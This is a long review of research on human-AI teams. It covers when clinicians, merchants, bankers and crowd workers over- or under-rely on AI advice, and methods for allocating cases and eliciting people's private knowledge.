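In six of the seven studies, clinicians were more likely to reject a useful correction from the AI than to give up a correct judgement. The exception is the colorectal study, in which endoscopists gave up more than a third of the correct judgements that the AI contradicted. The quiz teams were also more likely to reject a useful correction than to give up a correct answer, though they made both errors far less often than the clinicians.

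The colorectal team still outperformed both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone, because the AI corrected 827 of the endoscopists' errors and misled them 540 times. The colitis team also outperformed both its members, despite rejecting two thirds of the AI's useful corrections. So a team can achieve complementarity even if it often accepts wrong advice or often rejects correct advice. When people and the AI disagree, the people only have to be right more often than wrong, both when they switch to the AI's answer and when they keep their own.

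### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues conclude that teams can fall into a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. All four of the teams that fell short had an AI that was more accurate than the clinicians and failed the test of human correction.

Clinicians usually kept their correct judgements when the AI contradicted them, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped correcting it. The knee radiologists kept 91% of these judgements, and clinicians in the other three studies where the team fell short kept about 85%. Clinicians were most likely to abandon correct judgements in the colitis and colorectal studies, where they outperformed the AI. If the AI's superiority had caused the problem, they should have been most likely to do so where the AI outperformed them.

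Human correction failed mainly because clinicians also kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. If they had never abandoned a correct judgement, only the small-bowel team would have outperformed the AI, and the other three teams would still have done worse than it. By contrast, the knee team could have matched the AI by accepting 46 of the 238 correct AI answers it rejected, and the small-bowel team by accepting 21 of 350.

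A weaker version of the trap does fit. When an AI is more accurate, people have fewer of its errors to correct and more of its right answers to wrongly override, so sticking with their own answers does more harm even if their behavior stays the same.

However, if the radiologists had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have gained the 238 right answers they rejected but lost the 202 in which they had corrected it, a net gain of only 36. To gain much more, they would have had to recognize when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat all 238 rejections as avoidable.

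The studies' design may also have made clinicians look more stubborn than they would be at work. The clinicians always recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and people may be slower to change their minds once they have committed to an answer. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first might never form the correct judgement they would have reached alone, and a count based on first judgements leaves out those cases.

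The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies. The two that used a working system, on spine X-rays and colorectal lesions, had by far the lowest rates of rejection, at 19% and 23%. Perhaps real systems give more believable answers, or perhaps good suggestions were easier to recognise in those tasks. Seven studies, some of them small (12 radiologists in the knee study and seven orthopaedists in the spine study), are too few to tell these explanations apart.

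### When people know something the AI doesn't

The clinical counts don't record whether anyone had private knowledge. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) varied private knowledge directly in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*. Online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses in southern California. The AI's estimates used each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these details and knew that the AI had not used photographs, but about half also saw a photograph of each house. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's and then adjusted it. The analysis covered 101 people.

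| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Private knowledge let the team beat the AI. With the photograph, which the AI lacked, the team did better than either the people or the AI alone, although the AI was much more accurate than the people. Without it, the team's small lead over the AI could have been chance.

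The photograph reduced errors by about $51,000 for people working alone but by only $12,000 for people with the AI. Without a photograph, people made large errors that the AI's estimate also corrected, so the photograph had less left to fix when people had the AI. The smaller reduction therefore doesn't mean that the AI crowded out three quarters of the photograph's value.

A later paper on the same experiment, *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), uses a better measure. It calculates how much participants could have improved on the AI by choosing, for every house, whichever of the two estimates was closer to the price. The possible improvement was $42,995 without the photograph and $61,970 with it. Participants achieved 34% of it without the photograph and 45% with it. So participants who saw the photograph had more to contribute and also contributed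 a larger share of it.

People with the photograph gained $27,860 by using their own estimates when those were better, but lost a net $12,789 of that through their other adjustments. Some loss was inevitable because nobody could know beforehand which estimate would be closer.

The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in which the AI and people made mistakes on different cases. In it, 144 participants classified distorted photographs with one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on about 27% of the images, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people found difficult. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate fell to 25% with the ordinary AI and to 15% with the specially trained one. Teams can evidently underperform just because the AI tends to make mistakes on the same cases as its users, even if they defer to it no more than they should.

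### Overrides in shops and banks

An advantage of field experiments is that employees know their products and customers. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool flagged products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

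The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, so the retailer would have done better to follow the tool for every product than to let merchants overrule it whenever they chose. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and the losses came from mature and declining products. A merchant's knowledge of the market is most likely to help with growing products, because their sales histories are short and a poor guide to future sales.

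The retailer could therefore have known in advance which overrides to allow. However, growing products may be a small minority. In a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele counted 521 growing products among 17,476. Someone who looked only at the average effect of overrides could miss the cases where they help.

That later experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, had a different result. Merchants changed the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate what to stock. Their changes increased profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the system alone. People may do better when they correct an input than when they overrule the answer, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

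People's changes to forecasts have mixed effects in general. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the reduction was large. Planners may need a definite reason, such as a lost customer, to cut a forecast heavily, but optimism can be enough for them to raise one.

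Overrides can also leave quality unchanged. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, where an AI produced advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers who had the final say changed the advice substantially rather than deferring blindly, but its average quality neither fell nor improved.

The bankers made a difference when customers decided whether to follow the advice. The researchers gave customers money to invest and randomly assigned them advice from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, particularly on risky loans, and ended up better off. They followed the joint advice just as closely when the researchers labelled it as coming from a human. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people more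 comfortable with the advice, rather than more confident in its accuracy. Customers had been using the AI's advice too little, and comparing the bankers' accuracy with the AI's would not have revealed this.

### When each error costs more

On this evidence, deferring too much is not the main reason that teams fall short of the AI. When a more accurate AI advises people who have already made up their minds, they usually lose more by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. The AI was right in 56% of its disagreements with the knee radiologists, but they switched to its answer in only 13%. The merchants made a similar mistake with mature products.

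Over-reliance does more harm when the AI is wrong in most disagreements but people still find it convincing. The endoscopists switched in 53% of disagreements, although the AI was right in only 42% of them. Over-reliance also does more harm when people can't check an answer themselves, as in the experiments where participants accepted wrong advice on difficult questions instead of admitting they didn't know.

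A team can follow the AI too little overall and still lose private knowledge through over-reliance, because that knowledge tends to matter in disagreements where the person is right. In the earlier example of 100 cases, suppose the person follows the AI in a random half of each group. They lose 4.5 right answers by yielding in ten of the 20 cases where they have a private fact, and seven by keeping their own answer in 40 of the ordinary cases. Under-reliance loses more right answers, so a manager might reasonably tell this person to trust the AI more. But if the person then accepted every recommendation, the team would recover the seven and lose another 4.5. It would get 80 right, up from 77.5 but nine short of the 89 it could achieve.

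## Which cases should go to the person, the AI or both?

In the example of 100 cases, the team gets 89 right only if each case goes to whoever handles that kind of case better. Real teams also have a third option, which is to let the person decide after seeing the AI's recommendation. The allocation problem is to choose, for each case, the option with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = chance of an error × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

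Suppose a mistake costs $100 and the person's time costs $5 per case. For one kind of case, the AI alone is wrong 10% of the time, the person alone 8%, and the person with the AI's advice 4%. Including the person's time, the expected costs per case are $10, $13 and $9, so the person should decide with the AI's advice. If a mistake cost only $50, the expected costs would be $5, $9 and $7, and the AI should decide alone. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the general rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the expert's fee.

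The arithmetic is easy once the error rates are known. The error rate of a person advised by the AI is the hardest to find, because it depends on how people respond to the advice.

### When to withhold advice

A perfectly rational person who cares only about being right should always see the AI's advice, since they can ignore it if it is useless. They could also copy the AI every time, so they would never do worse than the AI alone. The only reason to leave such a person out is the cost of their time. (Someone who also wants to save effort may check less after seeing advice, and can then become less accurate, as in the earlier example of the doctor who stops testing.)

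Real people don't always combine advice with their own evidence correctly, and the radiologists did worse with some of the AI's predictions than without them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose estimating the benefit of advice for each kind of case:

value of showing advice = error rate without it − error rate with it

The system shows advice only where this value is positive. If it can do so only a limited number of times, it picks the cases where the value is largest. Estimating the value requires some people to decide the cases with advice and others to decide them without it. In two user studies, this rule did better than or about as well as letting participants choose when to see the advice, depending on the task. Participants may have followed advice less when they had not asked for it.

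### Predicting how people will respond

Testing every possible arrangement would take too many experiments. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues need only one set of measurements to predict how well different arrangements will work. Their method is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and for an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. It has three steps:

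1. Show people the AI's probability on every case, and measure how often they are right at each level. The result is a curve, V(x), the accuracy of people who see a probability of x.
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy at that level, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where the AI does better, let it decide.
3. For the remaining cases, work out whether to show the probability. People who don't see it for each case can still be told the average for the cases they receive, so their predicted accuracy is V(average).

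The curve V(x) is the "sufficient statistic" in the paper's subtitle because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think. Any effects of bias or laziness are already included in how often people are right.

The third step depends on the shape of the curve. In the experiment described below, people were right 73% of the time when the AI's probability was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. In an equal mixture of such cases, people who saw the probabilities would be right 76% of the time. If they knew only the average probability, 52.5%, the curve predicts they would be right about 63% of the time. When the curve sags in the middle like this (is convex), showing the probability is better than hiding it.

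### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve with 1,501 people online, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win $20 more.

Participants who saw the AI's probability that each statement was true were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But when that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the probability was 50%.

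The researchers then tested the predictions on another 2,000 people:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything, without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person decides everything, with advice | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

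The AI's advice helped when people had to decide every case. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, its advice on the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is because the AI's most useful predictions were also the ones good enough to act on without a person. On the remaining cases, people learned little from hearing that a statement was 45% or 60% likely to be true.

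Letting the AI decide the confident cases also saved people a lot of time. They spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with advice. The average across all statements, including those the AI decided, fell to 20 seconds in the table's last arrangement and 16 seconds in the one above it, which sent people slightly fewer statements.

Participants underused the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas giving the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists seemed to have the opposite problem, so advice to "trust the AI more" would not suit both groups. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis beforehand, and it assumes that everyone combines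 evidence in the same way.

The method can also predict what happens when the AI improves. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of them to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but involving people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points instead of 2.3. This assumes people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024.

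### When the method fails

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. This can be badly wrong when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose they have the same evidence and it tells them nothing useful, so the AI gives every case a 50% probability and the person is right half the time. If the evidence is instead conclusive, the AI is certain about every case, with half true and half false. A person told only the average, 50%, still gets every case right because they have the same evidence. They hear "50%" in both situations, so a single curve relating accuracy to the stated probability can't describe both.

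In the fact-checking experiment, the participants' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, but people without advice still did 1.6 points better than predicted, apparently because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray share much more information, so a hospital would need to test ways of dividing cases between them directly before relying on predictions from one curve. The assumption could also fail if people respond differently to advice worded as "probably false" and as "24% likely to be true".

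### Training an AI to pass cases on

Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure may give them cases they find even harder than the AI does. Learning to defer trains a model to take the person's ability into account. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one part of the model predicts the answer and another decides whether to keep the case or pass it to an expert. During training, the model receives a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, whether its own or the expert's, and can receive a further penalty for the expert's time whenever it passes on a case. Engineers adjust both parts to minimise the total penalty, so the model learns to pass on cases where the expert's advantage outweighs the penalty for their time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method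 so that the system also chooses what information the expert receives.

Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's doesn't combine the information behind them. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four equally likely diagnoses. The AI's test results narrow them down to two, and the patient's history, which only the doctor knows, narrows them down to a different pair. Only one diagnosis is in both pairs. The AI and the doctor each have a 50% chance of being right, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. Someone with both the test results and the history would always be right.

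### When private knowledge distorts the records

Learning to defer requires records of how well people decided in the past. For many decisions, those records show only the result of the option the person chose. A hospital knows how its treated patients did, but not how they would have done without treatment. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) shows how these missing outcomes mislead a system when doctors used information that nobody recorded.

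In a medical version of their example, a hospital has two equally common kinds of patient whose records look identical. Treatment is worth 2 to the first kind and 0 to the second, while going untreated is worth 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second. Doctors can partly tell the two kinds apart at the bedside, so they treat 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second.

| Policy | Value for first kind | Value for second kind | Average |
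|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Let doctors decide | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The doctors do best, but 80% of the patients they treated were of the first kind, so the records show an average benefit of 1.6 from treatment. A system built on the assumption that the records contain everything the doctors knew will predict a benefit of 1.6 from treating everyone, which is more than the 1.2 the doctors achieve. It will therefore stop passing these patients to doctors, and the average benefit will fall to 1.0. The better the doctors use their private knowledge, the more the records overstate what the AI could achieve without it.

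Gao and Yin address this by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could have influenced the doctors, then judging the AI by the worst result consistent with that limit. In the example, the right limit gives a worst case of 1.0 for treating everyone, so the system correctly leaves the patients to the doctors. The limit is hard to set because it concerns information that isn't in the data. If it is too low, the bias remains, and if it is too high, the system passes too many cases to people.

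The method did better than the alternatives in tests on loan applications and stroke treatment, but the researchers simulated the lenders and doctors. Another test used the answers of five real people who labelled scientific sentences, though the researchers created the hidden information by deleting some of the data. These tests show that the method can correct the bias when its assumptions are roughly right, but not how much private knowledge real doctors or lenders use.

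### When the person has different aims

In the cases so far, the person and the organisation have wanted the same thing. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models what happens when they want different things. In one of Xu's examples, social workers at a child protection service see an algorithm's risk score and also know facts the algorithm lacks, but they may investigate too rarely because investigating is a burden to them.

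In an example of the model with invented numbers, half of all reports need investigation. Missing one of these is a loss of 7 for the service and a needless investigation is a loss of 3, so the service wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 30%. The worker investigates only when the risk is above 60%. The worker's private knowledge correctly indicates whether a report needs investigation 80% of the time. An AI can also score each report's risk at 25% or 75%, and the worker sees the score.

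| Arrangement | Cost when AI's score is 25% | Cost when AI's score is 75% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker decides without the AI | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Worker always decides, with the AI | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.475 |
| Service decides from the AI's score | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Without the AI, the worker's private knowledge puts the risk at either 80% or 20%, and the worker and the service would agree on what to do in both cases. When the AI's score is 25%, even worrying private knowledge raises the estimate to only 57%. The service would investigate at that level, but the worker closes the case, so the AI's score makes decisions worse even though it is accurate.

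Keeping a human in the loop makes things even worse in this example. The service would investigate every case with a score of 75%, at an average cost of 0.75, and so would a worker with no private knowledge. But when this worker's private knowledge is reassuring, the estimated risk falls to 43%, so the worker closes cases that the service would want investigated, which raises the average cost to 1.20.

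Xu proves that delegating to the person is strictly better for the organisation only when the person's private knowledge could lead to either decision, and the organisation would agree with both if it had the same knowledge. Otherwise the organisation does at least as well by deciding from the score. Xu assumes that the person reasons perfectly, that everyone knows how the person's aims differ from the organisation's, and that only two decisions are possible. If the aims matched, neither more information nor the person's involvement could do harm, apart from taking time.

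The paper has no data of its own. Xu suggests that differing aims could explain why human-AI teams often disappoint. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the fact-checking experiment earned money for correct answers and still did worse than the AI when it was confident.

### Recommendations that fit what people know

An organisation can also change what the AI recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Using either fact alone led to the right decision 76% of the time.

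The ordinary algorithm gave the most accurate recommendation for each personality type. The complementary algorithm ignored engineers, because every engineer was a good hire and participants could see that. This changed its recommendation for only one personality type, from hiring to rejecting, because most applicants of that type were good hires but most of those who weren't engineers were bad ones.

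| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, but silent where participants should decide | 78.8% |
| Complementary, but silent where participants should decide | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

On its own, the complementary algorithm would have been less accurate than the ordinary one, but people did better with it. They often overrode its bad advice about engineers and got better advice about everyone else. Withholding some of the ordinary algorithm's recommendations also helped. The difference between the two complementary versions could have been due to chance.

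The researchers could design these recommendations because they knew exactly how the participants' private knowledge related to good hires. For organisations that have only records of past decisions, they propose a rule that learns from people's mistakes. It finds kinds of case where people working alone made one decision and were wrong at least half the time, and recommends the opposite. Elsewhere, it says nothing. (The half assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same and that people follow advice equally often whether they are right or wrong.)

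When the researchers applied this rule to decisions by the participants who had no recommendations, they did not find the complementary algorithm. They found it only when they assumed that people were much more likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong. This assumption turned out to describe these participants well, but nobody could have learned that from decisions people made without advice.

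### Cases that look the same to the AI

All these rules sort cases using information from the AI or the records, so they can't separate cases that differ only in what the person knows. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the 20 with a private fact look just like the other 80 in the records, so the AI is equally sure of all its answers. A rule that compares average accuracy will then give every case to the AI and get 80 right instead of 89. More data of the same kind would make the estimated averages more precise but wouldn't help find the 20 cases.

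If the person chooses which cases to hand over, they can use knowledge the AI lacks, although the image experiments showed how badly people may choose. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design an AI for people who delegate based on the features they can see. It shows that the best AI for this purpose can be a far better teammate than the AI that is most accurate alone, because a teammate needs to do well on the cases people give it.

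A rule can still make some use of private knowledge if recorded features show where people are likely to have it. The car parts retailer, for example, could have allowed overrides only for products whose sales were still growing.

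## How can a team keep private knowledge in its decisions?

When the records don't show which cases a person knows something about, a team has to get that knowledge from the person. It can try asking before the AI's answer appears, or it can try changing the question it asks, what the AI shows, or how it combines the person's judgement with the AI's.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

The simplest remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes them think about the case and gives the team a record of what they thought. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring people to decide first can reduce over-reliance.

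In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of AI advice affected physicians, who thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Those who saw the advice after making a first diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it alongside the patient's information, and then those with no AI. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice studied the patient's information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. They also gained more from correct advice that contradicted them, so committing to an answer first did not simply make them resist advice.

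A later trial found no clear benefit from having doctors go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% |
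| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

Just agreeing more often with an AI this strong would raise doctors' scores. The doctors also worked from the same written cases as the AI, so they had no private knowledge to lose. The trial is therefore better evidence about doctors' accuracy with a strong AI than about how to protect private knowledge.

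It also revealed a risk in letting the AI see the first judgement. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was supposed to disregard them when making its own diagnosis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% when the AI had. A doctor could easily mistake the repeated diagnoses for independent confirmation, so a team should keep the first judgement where the AI can't read it.

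Answering before seeing the AI's answer took doctors little extra time. Cases lasted about eleven minutes, and doctors who followed the instructions took a minute and a half longer when they answered first. The larger limitation is that people can still abandon what they wrote, as some of the hiring participants did after reading the AI's reasoning.

### Prompts about what the AI is missing

A team can also ask people to reflect on the AI's advice. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), some students had to write a short reason for accepting or rejecting each of eight AI writing suggestions. But people can justify accepting an AI's answer with the AI's own arguments, as most of the specialists in causal analysis did. Asking people what information the AI lacks targets private knowledge more directly.

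In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such prompts with 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw eight features of each house, three of which the model didn't use. One group got no prompt, another got a single message at the start naming those three features, and a third got that message and a reminder with every house.

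Experienced participants had tended to ignore the model, but with constant reminders they combined its prediction with the missing features. Less experienced participants who got the reminders gave more weight to the most useful missing feature, the rating of the house's materials and finish. On average, people without prompts came $17,466 closer to the true price than the model did, and those with constant reminders came $20,226 closer, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The single message made less experienced people less accurate than those who received no prompt.

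In the demand experiments, by contrast, telling people which features the algorithm used cut their errors by a quarter. The house-price participants may have needed this information less because they had practised on 12 houses and seen the true price of each. Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders could help more when people have many more facts to look through.

### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

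For numerical predictions, a team can ask a person how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for what the person knows and the algorithm doesn't use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and call the answer a private information adjustment.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 200 coats, and a buyer knows of a trend that will add 30. If the company asks for a full forecast, the buyer also has to estimate ordinary demand, which the algorithm has already done. If the buyer puts ordinary demand at 185, the full forecast is 215. The company sees a forecast 15 above the algorithm's and can't tell that the buyer knew of 30 extra sales but underestimated ordinary demand by 15. If the company asks only for an adjustment, the buyer says "add 30", and the company gets the right total of 230.

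In general, the two questions give the company different signals:

full forecast − algorithm's forecast = private knowledge + error on public data + error on private knowledge

adjustment = private knowledge + error on private knowledge

With enough past cases, the company can learn how much to discount a noisy signal, but it can't remove the noise. The table shows the typical error that remains after the best discount, assuming that the buyer's errors are random and unrelated and that private knowledge typically changes the right forecast by 20 coats. The algorithm alone is therefore typically off by 20.

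| Typical error on public data | Typical error on private knowledge | Final error, full forecast | Final error, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 20 | 15.6 | 14.1 |

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove in their model that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random errors on public data and shrinks with people's random errors on private knowledge. The advantage disappears if people make no random errors. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

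The method requires people to know what the algorithm already uses. A buyer who adds 30 for a trend that is already in the sales data counts it twice. Asking for an adjustment doesn't stop people from being too optimistic, but it makes the optimism easier to correct. The company can compare a buyer's adjustments with later sales and, if they are usually twice as large as they should be, start halving them.

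The same idea could help with double counting in diagnosis, although these experiments involved only forecasts. In the X-ray example, the doctor could report only that the patient's history divides the odds of disease by 4. Dividing the AI's odds of 3 to 1 by 4 gives the correct odds, 0.75 to 1, and counts the X-ray only once.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also show what it has found without recommending an answer. A doctor who hears only that the odds are 3 to 1 can't tell what evidence the odds are based on. If the AI instead marks a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor can see that they have already considered it.

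Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a sentence was accurate. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, which was worse than people. The researchers gave people different parts of the AI's output to help them judge those sentences.

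Of the nine kinds of help, only showing raters the search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. The separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply an overall gain somewhat larger than four points, so its exact size is uncertain. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

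The one success in nine attempts (p = 0.023) could be luck. In a follow-up, the AI decided the sentences where its confidence was high, and raters given evidence decided the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% in the first round, when raters had no help. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a later round with practised raters, the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The raters had no private facts, so the experiment doesn't show directly that evidence protects private knowledge.

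People also need to see evidence before they make up their minds. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), doctors judged whether emergency patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. An AI summary of the patient's information made no significant difference to accuracy on its own, but doctors who also got a recommendation were right more often than those with no AI. The difference between getting the summary alone and getting both could be due to chance. In about half of the decisions, doctors chose an initial answer before the patient's examination findings appeared.

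### When a clear recommendation works better

An AI system can give less definite advice without showing evidence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An expert panel had rated the possible treatments.

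| Advice from the AI | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of these kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, but physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. This is surprising because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

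The physicians did rely on the recommendation too much in that they chose the exact treatment it named more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. But when it was bad, many chose a treatment close to it on the scale of fluids and drugs, and these treatments were much more likely to be among the best than those further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Some who got several options found them confusing. A clear recommendation may give people something definite to compare with what they know, while a list of options adds answers to evaluate without adding evidence.

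*ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to point out important information that an existing recommendation doesn't reflect. This information improved the decisions of online participants and other language models. The method could reduce double counting of evidence, but it can't supply a fact that only the person knows.

### Adapting the advice to the person's confidence

People may stop listening to an AI if it contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes this with a mathematical model. In the model, people always keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the confident cases. If it agrees with them in 70% of those cases, they follow it only 70% of the time when they are unsure.

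The researchers propose training two AIs. One imitates people's judgements in cases where they tend to be confident, and the other specialises in cases where they tend to be unsure. The system shows the answer from whichever AI is more confident. This goes further than withholding or personalising advice, since the system may show an answer mainly because the person is likely to agree with it.

On photographs of dogs and everyday objects, the adaptive system raised team accuracy to 75.1%, from 69.1% with an ordinary AI. But the researchers simulated the team's decisions using their own model of how people respond, so the result shows only what would happen if people behaved that way. The adaptive system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so the team would have done better by following it on every photograph.

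The model assumes that people never yield when they are confident, so the AI's advice cannot crowd out what they know in those cases. The method is therefore meant for people who reject good advice when they are unsure. It could make people more certain of their mistakes, because the AI would tend to agree with them whenever they felt sure.

### Testing whether people know something the AI doesn't

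A team that has recorded people's own judgements can check whether they contain information the AI lacks. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because a doctor who makes more mistakes than the AI may still know something that would improve its predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) therefore asks whether experts add anything that no algorithm could have worked out from the recorded data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this into a method for combining judgements:

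1. Choose the range of models that the team could realistically use.
2. Sort past cases into groups whose members look alike to all those models. Within a group, no model's predictions should have more than a weak relationship with the outcome.
3. Check whether the expert's judgements are related to the outcome within each group.
4. Where they are, use them to predict the outcome. Where they aren't, ignore them.

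Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that no available model can distinguish, and half the patients have a collapsed lung. The models can do no better than give everyone a probability of 50%. A doctor who has examined the patients picks out 50 as ill, and 35 of them are. The team can then give those 50 patients a probability of 70% and the others 30%, which reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

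Alur and colleagues prove that the error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, minus a small allowance for groups whose members don't look exactly alike. Here the covariance is the share of patients who are both ill and picked out, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The guaranteed reduction is therefore 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which is the whole improvement in this example.

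On real X-rays, doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. But the method identified a subset of nearly 30% of patients for whom the doctors' judgement could improve the predictions.

A positive result may mean that the expert has private knowledge, but *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that the expert may instead be using the same data in a way that the models can't. A better model might learn to do that, but it couldn't learn what a doctor saw at the bedside if nobody recorded it.

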